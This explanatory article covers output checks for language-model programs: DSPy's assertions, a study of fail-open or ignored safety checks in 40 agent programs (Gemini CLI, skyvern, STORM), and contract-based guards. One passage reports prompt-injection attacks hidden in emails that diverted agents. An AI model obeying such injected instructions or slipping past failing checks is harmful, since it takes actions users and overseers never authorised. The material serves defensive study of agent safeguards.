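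They still differ over conditions that depend only on the program's own code. Tornow's company keeps more than 200 assertions in its server, and each one ends the process if it fails. Cloudflare's ban makes that style harder to write, although the published rule mentions only `unwrap()`, not `assert!`.

Gradual releases also strengthen Tornow's case for crashing. If a bad file reaches one percent of servers and they panic, the jump in errors is easy to detect, and the system can withdraw the file before it goes further. FL's zeros would have produced no such jump, so a release system that counted only server errors would have sent the file to every server.

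## DSPy: assertions written for language-model programs

Cloudflare's feature file was almost always valid, and an invalid file like the one that stopped its new proxy meant somebody at the company had made a mistake. Any reply from a language model can break a rule, even if the program that called the model has no bug. In December 2023 Arnav Singhvi and colleagues proposed two statements for checking replies, `Assert` and `Suggest`. They wrote them for DSPy, an open-source Python library for building programs out of calls to language models.

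Most programs that use a language model instruct it with a *prompt*, text that a programmer writes by hand and keeps adjusting. A DSPy programmer instead declares the inputs and outputs, for example `question -> answer`, and the library writes the prompt. The programmer can connect several calls to the model with ordinary Python code. An *optimiser* can then improve the prompts by running the program on examples and scoring the results. According to DSPy's *Roadmap Sketch* (2024), the research began at Stanford in February 2022, and the library had 160,000 downloads a month by August 2024.

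### A search query that was too long

DSPy's standard example is a program that answers questions requiring facts from more than one article. A model writes a search query, the program fetches passages, and the model uses them to write a second query. The model then answers using the passages from both searches.

The programmer wants each query to be at most 100 characters long. Each should also differ from the earlier ones, because the same query would fetch the same passages. In simplified form:

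```python
def answer(question):
    passages, earlier = [], [question]
    for step in range(2):
        query = write_query(passages, question)       # calls the model
        dspy.Suggest(len(query) <= 100,
                     "Use at most 100 characters.")
        dspy.Suggest(is_new(query, earlier),
                     "Do not repeat any of these: " + "; ".join(earlier))
        earlier.append(query)
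        passages += search(query)
    return write_answer(passages, question)           # calls the model
```

The list of earlier queries starts with the question itself, so a query that just copies the question also fails.

DSPy's old documentation illustrates the length check with a question about an actress who appeared in the short film *The Shore* and was the youngest ever to play Ophelia for the Royal Shakespeare Company.

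1. The model writes a query of 114 characters. It starts with `actress who played Ophelia in Royal Shakespeare Company production of Hamlet` and goes on to describe the film.
2. The program measures the query, and the condition is false.
3. DSPy returns to the call that wrote the query. It builds a new prompt from the same question and passages, and adds the rejected query and the programmer's message about length.
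4. The model writes `"actress Ophelia RSC Hamlet" + "actress The Shore"`, which has 50 characters, and the program continues.

DSPy allowed two retries by default. If the last retry also failed, `Assert` raised an error and stopped the program, while `Suggest` logged the failure and let the program continue.

Retrying rarely helps after an ordinary assertion fails. If the bank's `save` routine rejects a transfer of 900, it will reject the same transfer again. Eiffel's `rescue` clause can run a routine a second time, but it usually has to change something first. A language model, however, may well reply differently when asked again, especially if the new prompt includes the reason the program rejected the first reply.

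The new query meets the rule, but it isn't very good. The passages already named Kerry Condon as the young Ophelia, so the program only needed to search for her name and the film. The check tested length, which is easy to measure, but a short query can still search for something the program already has.

In a conference talk, *DSPy Assertions*, Singhvi (2024) gave a more successful example. The model was asked when a certain criminologist's university was founded, and its first query repeated most of the question's wording. The passages already showed that he taught at the University of Maryland, and after the retry the model searched for the university instead.

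### Asserting something nobody believes

Neither statement is an assertion as the first section defines the term. Nobody believes that a model will always stay within 100 characters, and a longer query doesn't prove that the program has a bug. `Assert` and `Suggest` are *output checks*, code that tests a model's reply before the program uses it. They resemble the `if` that validates the customer's input on line 20 of the bank program.

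DSPy's maintainers recommended `Assert` during development, so that programmers would notice failures early, and `Suggest` during evaluation, when one bad reply should not interrupt a run over hundreds of questions. McConnell's policy for ordinary assertions was similar. Programmers also had to turn on the retries with an extra call, much as Java programmers have to turn on assertions.

Programmers can also use the checks with the optimiser, which runs a "teacher" version of the program on sample questions, keeps the runs that score well, and puts them into the prompts of a "student" version as worked examples. They can put the checks in the teacher alone or in both versions. If only the teacher has checks, the student's prompts contain good examples, but nothing tests the student's own replies.

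This resembles what Hoare's sailor did with the life jacket. Singhvi conceded the student might not always follow the teacher's example, and said that giving the student the checks too let it correct itself.

Checking the length of a query takes almost no time if the check passes. A failure takes far longer to handle than a failed comparison in C, because each retry calls the model again and makes the user wait.

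### What the 2023 experiments found

The team tested the statements with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was popular at the time. The questions came from HotPotQA, a collection of questions that each require facts from several articles to answer. The team used 200 for training, 300 for development and 500 for the final test.

The four tasks were writing short answers, long answers with citations, multiple-choice quiz questions, and tweets that answered a question. The team measured how often replies obeyed the rules and, separately, how good the final result was.

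With the checks, replies obeyed the rules up to 164 percent more often, and the program produced up to 37 percent more high-quality responses. Both figures are the largest gains, not averages. In the talk, Singhvi gave more detail on two tasks:

| Task | Rules | Gain in following the rules | Gain in the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | A citation every one or two sentences, and each source supports the text | 13 to 14 percent for sources supporting the text | More of the texts contained the right answer |
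| Quiz questions | Valid JSON, the right answer among the choices, and believable wrong answers | Almost 60 percent for valid JSON | 40 to 45 percent more valid questions |

JSON is a standard text format that other programs can read. The gain of almost 60 percent is probably in percentage points and may be the same result as the 164 percent gain. For example, a rise from 36 to 95 valid replies per hundred is a gain of 59 percentage points, or 164 percent.

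The quiz's final measure seems to have combined rules the program already enforced, so much of that gain counts the same rule-following twice. The gain is also larger than the 37 percent maximum, so the two figures presumably measure different things. The long answers are a better test, because a text can have enough citations without containing the right answer. Singhvi reported an improvement there as well.

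Length and format are easy to test in Python, but the team needed a language model to judge whether a source supported a sentence or whether a wrong answer was believable. If the same model both triggers retries and scores the results, some of the gain may come from replies that pass its checks without being better.

Other parts of DSPy had produced larger gains in correct answers. In earlier experiments that Singhvi cited, replacing a single plain call with a program that had several steps and optimised prompts, but no assertions, raised GPT-3.5's score on these questions from 34.3 to 54.7 percent, and that of Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, from 27.5 to 50 percent.

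The JSON result is now mostly of historical interest. DSPy's maintainers wrote that, by August 2024, *constrained decoding* had helped make structured replies mainstream. This technique blocks any next piece of text that would break the required format as the model writes, so a later format check has little to catch. It doesn't help with a rule such as "the source supports this sentence", which no grammar can express.

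### What became of the two statements

In the same roadmap, the maintainers listed assertions among DSPy's four core concepts and planned to invest more in them, but version 2.6 replaced them. The old documentation now opens with a notice that assertions are "deprecated and NOT supported". The notice refers readers to the `Refine` module or to `Suggest`, although DSPy's current reference lists neither `Suggest` nor `Assert`.

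DSPy's *Output Refinement* names `BestOfN` and `Refine` as the replacements but doesn't explain the change. The closest thing to an explanation is a line by Omar Khattab, the project's leader, in the release notes for DSPy 2.6.0: "Simplify built-in modules. Prepare for assertions v2."

That line suggests that Khattab wanted simpler code, and it isn't evidence that the checks had failed. The old statements had to interrupt a program partway through, return to an earlier call and change its prompt. The new modules wrap a single call and leave the rest of the program unchanged, so they are probably easier to maintain.

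`BestOfN` makes the same call up to N times and scores each reply with a function that the programmer supplies. It sets the model's randomness high enough for the replies to vary, and stops as soon as one reaches a chosen threshold. The length rule might become:

```python
def short_enough(args, reply):
    return 1.0 if len(reply.query) <= 100 else 0.0

write_query = dspy.BestOfN(module=query_writer, N=3,
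                           reward_fn=short_enough, threshold=1.0)
```

`Refine` adds advice between attempts. It gives a model the program's code, the scoring function's code and a record of the failed attempt, and prompts it to suggest changes. `Refine` then puts this advice in the next prompt as a hint, so the programmer no longer has to write an error message.

Suppose `BestOfN` gets three queries, of 114, 130 and 105 characters, and all three score 0. In DSPy's source code, a later reply replaces an earlier one only if it scores higher, so `BestOfN` returns the first query and the program searches with that 114-character query. `BestOfN` raises no error, logs nothing, and doesn't include the score in the returned reply. The code for `Refine` ends the same way.

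| | After a failed attempt | If no attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| `Assert` | Retries with the programmer's message | Stops the program |
| `Suggest` | Retries with the programmer's message | Logs the failure and continues |
| `BestOfN` | Retries without a message | Returns the highest-scoring reply |
| `Refine` | Retries with a model's advice | Returns the highest-scoring reply |

The new modules limit the number of exceptions, such as those caused by a lost network connection. `BestOfN` prints a message after an exception and tries again, but too many exceptions can stop the program. In the documentation's example, a limit of 1 raises an error after the first failure, but the published code raises it only after the second. A reply that breaks every rule can't stop the program unless the scoring function raises an exception.

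### Choosing the best reply and rejecting a bad one

An assertion either passes or fails, and a failure triggers some action. A score ranks the replies. DSPy's *Built-in module variants* explains that the score determines which reply to keep, and the threshold only determines when to stop looking for a better one.

Ranking works well for qualities that are a matter of degree. In another of DSPy's examples, a summary should have about 75 words, and its score is

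1 − |words − 75| / 125,

or 0 if that is negative. A threshold of 0.9 accepts anything from 63 to 87 words. If the only summaries on offer have 100, 120 and 150 words, they score 0.8, 0.64 and 0.4, and the program returns the shortest. Few users would mind an extra 25 words, and most would rather have that summary than an error message.

Now suppose the bank uses a model to turn customers' emails into transfers. A customer has 500 in the current account, and the model drafts transfers of 900, 700 and 600. A programmer who scores each draft by how little it overdraws the account will get the transfer of 600, which still leaves the balance at −100. A precondition that the transfer not exceed the balance would have rejected all three drafts.

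More attempts can also make an unreliable judge less useful. Suppose a model always answers some question wrongly, and the judge accepts 2 percent of wrong answers, with each mistake independent of the others. `Assert` allows two retries, or three attempts in total, so the chance that a wrong answer gets through is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent. DSPy's summary example allows up to 50 attempts, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

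A programmer who wants the old behaviour can test the chosen reply once more:

```python
reply = write_query(passages=passages, question=question)
if len(reply.query) > 100:
    raise ValueError("no query was short enough")
```

The second test takes almost no time for a simple rule like this one. If a rule needs a model to judge it, the test requires another model call, which may return a different verdict each time. The bank's rule doesn't need a model because it only compares two numbers, and `save` already contains that comparison. If enabled, the assertion on line 8 will stop the transfer of 600 whether a person or a model chose the amount.

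## Forty agent programs: checks that are present but do not bind

The assertion in `save` can stop a model's bad transfer because the money can't move until that line has run. Many programs that act on a model's replies have checks too, but some of those checks test only part of what matters, and some programs go ahead whatever the result. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, measured how often this happens in 40 popular open-source *agents*, programs that carry out steps chosen by a language model.

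The 40 programs include research, finance and personal assistants, tools that operate a web browser, and coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Together they have 13.4 million lines of code. The study covers their 496 *call sites*, the places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

### A contract written without the code

To find missing checks, Weng and colleagues needed a separate list of what each call site ought to check, because a program's code shows only the checks it has. They borrowed Meyer's Design by Contract, with preconditions on the request, postconditions on the reply, and a third group for the instructions in the prompt. A programmer can sometimes prove an ordinary routine's postcondition from its code, but nobody can do that for a language model, so a postcondition on its reply is known to hold only where the program tests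 it.

Weng and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, draft two contracts for each call site and compare them. It did this in four separate sessions, so that what it read in one could not influence another:

| Session | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The call site and the code around it | What the call must achieve, without saying how |
| Derivation | Only the specification | The *expected contract*, which lists what the call needs |
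| Extraction | Only the code | The *implemented contract*, which lists what the program enforces |
| Comparison | The specification and both contracts | A verdict on each expected constraint |

Suppose the bank's email program went through this process. The specification might say that the program needs one transfer that the customer asked for and is allowed to make. From that sentence alone, the derivation session might produce three constraints: the amount is positive and within the balance, the destination account belongs to the customer, and the email asks for a transfer. The session must describe a failure that could happen without each constraint, and leave out any constraint that would reject a legitimate reply.

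The extraction session might then show that the code checks only that the reply is valid JSON and that the amount is positive. The verdict on the amount would be *partial*, because the program checks for only some bad values, and the verdict on the other two constraints would be *missing*. A constraint can also be *misplaced*, if the program enforces it too late or too weakly, or *conflicting*, if the program permits what the constraint forbids. Weng and colleagues call every verdict other than *satisfied* a gap.

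Three of the researchers reviewed the model's work, making 17,428 judgments. Two labelled items independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They checked every verdict, but only samples of the output from the two largest steps, including the extraction of the implemented contracts. Like the model, they reviewed the expected contracts without the code.

The two reviewers agreed closely on the verdicts, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on both Gwet's AC1 and the better-known Cohen's kappa. On whether the expected contracts were sound, they scored 0.95 on AC1 but only 0.60 on kappa. Both measures correct for agreement by chance, but kappa drops sharply when almost every answer is the same. If two reviewers each approve 97 contracts out of 100 and reject a different three, they agree on 94 of them, yet kappa is about −0.03 while AC1 is 0.94. Weng and colleagues therefore had a good reason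 to prefer AC1, but the reviewers in this example never agree on which contracts are bad, and a low kappa is a warning of that.

The specification is the weak point of the blind design, because the session that writes it has seen the code and could copy the programmer's omissions. The code-blind reviewers flagged 48 specifications as too close to the existing program. Excluding these changed the overall share of gaps by less than one percentage point, so such copying was probably limited.

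### What the percentages measure

The study's main figures have different denominators, which makes them easy to confuse:

| Figure | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 917 outputs of model calls | Outputs that can decide what the program does next, or that it runs as code |
| 67% | 1,617 constraints in the request | Instructions to the model that the program never verifies |
| 82% | Call sites | Sites with at least one check in code before the call and one after it |
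| 72% | Expected postconditions | Those with a gap |
| 5.3% | 492 call sites | Sites that satisfy their whole expected contract |

An output is one usable part of a reply, such as the choice of a tool, and a single reply may contain several. Of the outputs that can reach a decision, 73 percent go only to the program or to other models, so no user sees them before they take effect. Even among the coding assistants, the share of outputs that reach decisions ranges from none to all. How much to leave to the model therefore seems to be each team's choice rather than something the kind of work dictates.

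The 67 percent includes instructions that no code could verify, such as a request to reason carefully. But 268 of the unverified constraints, roughly a quarter, concern the form of the output, which code can always check. TradingAgents, a program that analyses shares, tells its model to pick at most eight market indicators and to use their exact names. The code checks only that the reply contains a request to use a tool. Checking the number of indicators and their names as well would take almost no time.

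Of the postconditions that programmers had written, 97 percent run as code, but 72 percent of the postconditions that the calls need have a gap. The programmers had checked replies often, but mostly for form. A program with such checks would accept a transfer that overdraws the account if the reply was correctly formatted. The most common constraints after a call extract the usable part of the reply (557 cases) or handle errors and retry (479). Only 114 test whether a value is in an allowed set or range.

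The 5.3 percent figure is a strict measure because a call site counts only if it fully meets every expected constraint, and the average site has between five and six. If programs met each constraint 90 percent of the time, independently, a site with five constraints would satisfy its whole contract only 59 percent of the time. The median site satisfies one third of its contract, which is a fairer summary but still a poor result.

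At the call sites that steer the program, 61 percent of the expected constraints have a gap, against 66 percent at the others. One might expect a larger difference, because a bad reply usually does more harm when it chooses an action than when somebody only reads it, which makes *L* larger in the inequality *c* < *p*(*L* − *S*).

### STORM: everything except "No"

STORM writes Wikipedia-like articles on topics that users suggest. Before starting, it prompts a model to judge whether the topic is appropriate. The model should answer "Yes.", or "No." followed by one of four numbered reasons. In simplified form:

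```python
def check_topic(topic):
    try:
        reply = ask_model(RULES + topic)
        if reply.startswith("No"):
            return "Sorry, the input is inappropriate."
    except Exception:
        return "Sorry, the input is inappropriate."
    return "Approved"
```

The function approves any reply that doesn't begin with those two letters:

| What comes back | Result |
|---|---|
| `Yes.` | Approved |
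| `No. The input violates reason 2` | Rejected |
| `no, this violates reason 2` | Approved |
| `I can't help with that topic.` | Approved |
| `Nothing here violates the rules.` | Rejected |
| No reply, because the connection failed | Rejected |

The function fails closed when the request fails, but fails open when it doesn't recognise the reply. The fourth row is the most worrying, because a model is probably most likely to refuse when the topic is bad. The fifth row is a false alarm.

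Of the four treatments of an assertion, this most resembles *assume*. The code is correct if every reply begins with "Yes" or "No", but nothing tests whether it does. STORM's programmer left out the case that was never supposed to occur, as the compiler did in Regehr's example. The consequences are milder than in C because the program still has a defined behaviour in that case, which is to approve the topic.

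If the program approved only replies that begin with "Yes", it would reject topics by default instead of approving them. It would then reject some acceptable topics because the model worded its approval differently, but the user could try again.

### Gemini CLI: five ways to allow, one way to deny

Google's Gemini CLI is a coding assistant that runs commands on a programmer's computer. Gemini CLI's documentation lists an optional security checker, off by default, that uses a model to write and enforce rules for the assistant's use of tools. For each proposed action, the program prompts a model to answer allow, deny or ask the user. Weng and colleagues found that the code then does roughly this:

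```
if the request to the model fails:     ALLOW
if the reply is empty:                 ALLOW
if the program can't parse the reply:  ALLOW
otherwise:                             follow the model's answer
```

Five of the function's six return paths allow the action. When the checker fails, the result is the same as if the user had never turned it on. This is closest to *ignore*, but the user believes that the check is running.

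Two safeguards later in the program would have blocked the action if the checker had raised an exception. Neither is triggered, because the checker turns every failure into an ordinary ALLOW. Cloudflare's old proxy had a similar flaw, turning a missing bot score into an ordinary 0. In both programs, later code could have handled a missing answer sensibly if the answer had been marked as missing.

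The setting that turns on the checker is named after Conseca, a design that Tsai and Bagdasarian developed at Google and described in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025). In their version, a model writes the rules for each task, but ordinary code compares every action with the rules and rejects whatever they don't permit, so the comparison can't return an empty or unreadable reply. Gemini CLI uses a model for the comparison as well, so its programmers had to decide how to handle such replies. Under the stricter original design, Tsai and Bagdasarian's test agent completed an average of 12 out of 20 tasks, compared with 14 without the rules.

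Weng and colleagues found fail-open handling at 128 call sites in 30 of the 40 programs. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter designed to fail closed. It reads what programmers type to a coding assistant and blocks messages that contain passwords or confidential data. It also blocks a message if the model judging it takes longer than ten seconds, returns something unreadable or gives an unknown verdict. Park and colleagues chose this design because nobody can take back a leaked secret, while a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer.

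Their results also show how often a checker can fail. The model they mainly used returned valid JSON for 834 of 927 test messages, so about one reply in ten was malformed. With a model like that, a checker that treated every malformed reply as ALLOW would let through a tenth of all actions unexamined. (Two of the four models they tried returned valid JSON every time, so the rate depends heavily on the model.)

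Blocking every malformed reply would also have stopped many more harmless messages. The filter wrongly blocked 3 percent of them, and that figure would have risen to about 13 percent if the malformed replies were spread evenly. Park and colleagues avoided this with extra code that recovered the verdict from a malformed reply. A team that wants its checker to fail closed therefore has a strong reason to make failures rare first.

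### skyvern: a denial that nothing reads

skyvern carries out tasks in a web browser. It has a policy engine that decides whether each action is permissible, and in the researchers' tests the engine reached the right answer. The code that performs the action never looks at it. The structure is roughly:

```python
decision = policy.check(action)     # returns "deny"
browser.perform(action)             # runs anyway
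```

The policy engine denied a click in each of five test runs, but the browser clicked anyway in four of them. The fifth run ended differently because of a flagged link, which was unrelated to the ignored denial.

This resembles *report*, or the *observe* setting in C++26, since the program evaluates the condition and continues whatever the result. Weng and colleagues say the policy "only observes". Observing first can be a sensible way to introduce a check. Google ran its bounds checks in tests long before it enabled them for all its services, and a team might similarly record what a new policy would have blocked, count the false alarms, and enforce it later. But a programmer who sees a call to a policy engine may reasonably conclude that the engine protects the user.

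Following Holzmann's rule that callers must check return values would have caught the mistake. Another remedy is to put the check where the action can't bypass it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that intercepts each tool call before the program executes it and either passes it, blocks it, or sends advice back to the model. If the model runs out of retries without fixing the problem, the guard blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. By contrast, DSPy's `BestOfN` returns its best attempt even if every attempt broke the rule.

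### How many gaps mattered, and what the repairs did

To find out which gaps could affect security, Weng and colleagues traced by hand what the program does with each output. They then tested the gaps that remained and patched the ones they could trigger:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Gaps between the expected and implemented contracts | 1,697 |
| Gaps on outputs that could cause a security problem | 290 |
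| Gaps where the missing constraint would have prevented or limited it | 114 |
| Separate faults behind those 114 gaps | 60 |
| Faults that the researchers triggered | 38 |
| Faults where a patch stopped the original test case | 38 |
| Faults that a patch closed completely | 23 |

The patches ranged from 1 line to 366. They stopped 35 of 38 variants, one for each test case. Most of the faults that were only partly fixed needed a judgment about meaning that simple code can't make, or stronger isolation than a patch could add.

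This is good evidence that enforcing a missing constraint in code helps, but weaker evidence about false alarms. The researchers could run a program's existing tests for only 19 of the patched faults. All those tests passed, but nobody has measured how often the patches would reject a good reply in daily use.

Five of the 60 faults needed only a mistake by the model, and another 17 could arise from either a mistake or an attack. JARVIS, a program that chooses among other AI models to do a task, picked one from outside its list of candidates in all five test runs. The model had invented names that happened to exist in the full catalogue. Checking that the chosen name was on the list would have caught this.

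Gaps of this kind, where a program fails to check that an action is one it offered, were the most dangerous. The study includes 138 of them, and in 23 the missing check would have prevented or limited a security problem, compared with 1 of 146 cases of fail-open handling. This may be partly because a fail-open check does harm only when the checker fails and the proposed action is also bad, which may be rare. The study gives little evidence that faults like the one in Gemini CLI's checker often lead to harm.

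The tests also used one substitute model, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash, instead of the model each program normally uses. Of the 22 faults that never triggered, 15 were stopped because the model, or a safety system around it, declined to produce the bad value. The programs' own checks did not stop those faults, so a team that switches to another model could lose that protection even if its code stays the same.

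### How far to trust the expected contracts

The researchers found no security consequence for about 83 percent of the gaps. The largest group, 716 gaps, involved problems that arose before the model replied, such as a vague prompt. In another 303 cases, another check stopped the bad value or narrowed it to a safe range, so the program as a whole was sounder than the call site alone.

The other gaps are not all harmless. The researchers set aside 132 gaps because these could at worst make a run fail or lower the quality of its result. STORM, for instance, can write an empty section into an article. A reader would notice that, but might not notice a wrong figure. A wrong result that looks right, which Hoare feared most, also falls into this group if it gives nobody unauthorised access.

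The larger uncertainty is whether the expected contracts are right. Nobody who worked on the 40 programs wrote or agreed to them. Weng and colleagues accept that other analysts might choose slightly different constraints, and for a few of the patched faults the remaining risk was outside the constraint or one the developers had knowingly accepted. The same model also wrote the specifications, the expected contracts and the comparisons. Separate sessions stop it copying, but if it tends to misjudge what a certain kind of program needs, it will do so in every session. Garlington made a similar objection to having a second person write the assertions for Ariane's software.

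All 40 programs have gaps, and the share of unmet constraints ranges from 33 to 85 percent. Because every program fails the test, it may be too strict. The 38 triggered faults are the study's strongest evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a contract should contain. In each case, the program did something it should not have done, and a patch stopped it.

Other researchers have found widespread problems by different methods. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2024) examined 100 GitHub projects and found more than three types of defect in 77 percent of them. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to check 692 open-source systems for nine poor practices, such as not requesting a structured reply, and found at least one in 73.5 percent. Some of those practices only make a program slower or harder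 to maintain, so neither result confirms the figures for contracts. But both results make it less likely that Weng and colleagues happened to choose 40 projects whose developers were unusually careless.

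## Which arguments hold for checks on language-model output

A check on a model's reply can easily misjudge it, so adding every check that the 40 agent programs lacked would not necessarily improve them. The old arguments about keeping assertions enabled in production still help a team choose which checks to add, though some of those arguments change considerably when a model produces the value being checked.

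### "Tested code needs no checks"

This was the second argument on Walter Bright's list. It holds to some extent for ordinary code, because a routine that passes a test today will normally pass it tomorrow. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for specifying business agents, points out that Design by Contract assumes compiled code gives the same output for the same input. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a passed test is only one sample of its behavior.

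The model can also change while the program stays the same. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested in *HALLMARK* how well language models detect invented references in scientific papers. In May, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of the genuine references. In September, under the same name, it flagged 15.4 percent. The researchers reached the model through another company's service, so the change may have happened there. Either way, a program that relied on it would have raised about twice as many false alarms with no change to its code.

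A check can become less accurate as the world changes, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged as fabricated 41 percent of genuine papers mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 76 percent of those from 2024 and 2025. Models with older training data tended to treat any unfamiliar paper as fabricated.

The argument from testing is much weaker for language-model output than it was for SQLite, whose developers had both proved and tested their assertions. There is no proof that a model's next reply will be correct, and earlier tests are weak evidence about it.

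### "Checks are too slow"

A call to a model often takes a second or more, while most programs can compare an amount with a balance in far less than a millisecond. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) timed checks that a database makes as it applies an agent's change. A check on the exact conditions the change needed took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. That adds about 0.01 percent to a two-second model call, far less than the 0.3 percent that Google accepted for its bounds checks.

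A second model acting as judge, by contrast, needs a model call of its own. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that a single verifier can, in the worst cases, make a task take 28.9 times as long and cost 53.2 times as much, mostly because of the extra model calls.

Testing the format or range of an output adds too little delay to justify leaving the test out, but having a language model judge the output is slow enough that developers should consider whether it is needed. Programmers faced the same choice with assertions, because a bounds check is fast and checking that a whole list is sorted takes longer.

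### "A failure proves a bug"

This argument doesn't carry over to language-model output. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes a way of controlling agents, explains that in Meyer's method the supplier is code, so a violation is a defect in a component whose behaviour is in principle knowable. If a model drafts a transfer of 900 from a balance of 500, a programmer can't find and correct a faulty line in the model.

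Programmers should expect some bad replies from a language model, so output checks, like input validation, belong in ordinary code that no flag can remove from a build. The program needs a planned response for when a reply fails a check, such as retrying, asking the customer or passing the case to a member of staff.

Some contracts for agents allow occasional failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard constraints, which the agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. An agent satisfies the contract if, with at least a stated probability, it keeps every hard constraint and recovers in time whenever it breaks a soft one.

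The best argument for crashing, that it gets the bug fixed, is also somewhat weaker for language-model output, because one bad reply gives the programmer little to fix. A rising share of bad replies, however, may mean that the provider has changed the model or that a colleague has made the prompt worse, and a team can notice the rise only if it counts the failures.

Ordinary assertions still work in code that runs after an output check. If the bank's program rejects every transfer that would overdraw an account before it calls `save`, an assertion failure on line 8 again proves there is a bug, either in the output check or in code that bypassed it.

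### When a stopping check pays

The inequality *c* < *p*(*L* − *S*) applies to a check that catches every error and never rejects a good value. Evaluating an output check also requires its detection rate *d*, the share of bad replies it catches, and its false-alarm rate *q*, the share of good replies it rejects. As before, *p* is the probability of a bad reply, *L* the loss if it gets through, *S* the loss from a stop, and *c* the cost of running the check.

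Without the check, the expected loss per reply is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is

*c* + *p*[*dS* + (1 − *d*)*L*] + (1 − *p*)*qS*.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the check pays when

*p·d*·(*L* − *S*) > (1 − *p*)·*q·S* + *c*.

The left side is the saving from the bad replies the check catches, and the right side is the cost of false alarms and of running the check. When *d* = 1 and *q* = 0, the inequality reduces to the earlier one.

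Suppose, using invented figures, that one reply in a hundred is bad. A judge model rejects 90 percent of the bad replies and 2 percent of the good ones, and it costs one cent per reply. Each rejection takes up a dollar's worth of somebody's time.

| Check | Loss from a bad reply | Saved per reply | Spent per reply | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | $50 | 44.1 cents | 3.0 cents | Yes |
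| Judge model | $2 | 0.9 cents | 3.0 cents | No |
| Exact check in code, *q* = 0, *c* close to 0 | $2 | 0.9 cents | Almost nothing | Yes |

The judge breaks even when a bad reply costs about $4.31. An exact check that takes almost no time is worth running whenever a bad reply costs more than a stop, even if the check catches only a few of them.

*L* is the hardest number to estimate. The rule also treats each reply separately, whereas *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for a chain of steps that pass results to one another. There, a check removes only the errors that a step inherits, so even a perfect check helps little if the step often introduces new ones. The paper's rule has no term for false alarms, which can determine whether a check is worthwhile in a long run.

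### Fifty checks in one run

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may pass through dozens of checks. Suppose there are 50, each rejects 2 percent of good replies, and their errors are independent. A run in which the agent makes no mistakes has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, chance of passing them all. The other 64 percent of these runs stop at least once. To keep that figure below 5 percent, each check could reject only about 1 in 1,000 good replies.

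The 64 percent depends on independence. If all 50 checks misfired on the same unusual runs, only 2 percent of sound runs would stop.

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used Mistral Small, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different company made no further measurable difference.

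Such overlap makes a model less useful for checking the output of similar models. Suppose a writer model and a reviewer model each fail on 10 percent of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 percent. With a 90 percent overlap, both fail on about 9.5 percent, so the reviewer misses nearly everything the writer gets wrong. A detection rate measured on a different model's mistakes could greatly overstate how many of the writer's mistakes the reviewer catches.

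### What the 2026 experiments measured

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) compared exact checks directly with a judge. Their system, ContrAgent, turns written rules into contracts that ordinary code tests before each action. A contract might require approval before a refund and limit the refund's amount. When an action breaks a rule, the code blocks it and sends the model a short explanation so it can try something else.

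They tested it on customer-service tasks in seven settings, including a bank and a library, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Some tasks were permissible under the rules and others were not:

| How the program applies the rules | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% | None |
| Puts them in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
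| A second model judges each action | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts in code | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

A typical task took 1.96 seconds without any rules. The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as the contracts did, but it also wrongly stopped most of the permitted ones.

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks blocked by rules in the prompt fell from 94 to 45 percent, while the share blocked by contracts stayed at 98 percent. The difference matters because agent programs never verify 67 percent of the constraints in their requests, according to Weng and colleagues.

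These results probably overstate how well the contracts work. Xiao and colleagues built them from the benchmark's own published rules, which are clearer and more complete than most companies' policies. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

A second experiment bears on Hoare's point that attackers look for the cases testers miss. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models, in which an attacker had hidden instructions in emails and other text the agent read. The contracts cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent and blocked 0.8 percent of legitimate work. But the researchers took the list of legitimate targets partly from each task's reference answer, which a deployed program wouldn't have. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful action for the contracts to block, such as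 those that only diverted the agent from its task.

Exact code can still raise false alarms if it tests the wrong condition. Zheng and colleagues studied what happens when data changes between an agent's reading it and acting on it. In the bank, suppose that a model reads a balance of 500 and drafts a transfer of 300. Three checks might guard the transfer:

| What changes in the meantime | Block if anything in the database changed | Block if this account's record changed | Block if the balance is below 300 |
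|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's address | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| This customer's phone number | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| This customer's balance falls to 100 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

In scripted tests with 1,600 harmless changes, the first kind of check blocked every action, the second blocked 80 percent, and the third blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe action that the rules covered, but the third let through all five hazards that Zheng and colleagues had deliberately left outside its rules.

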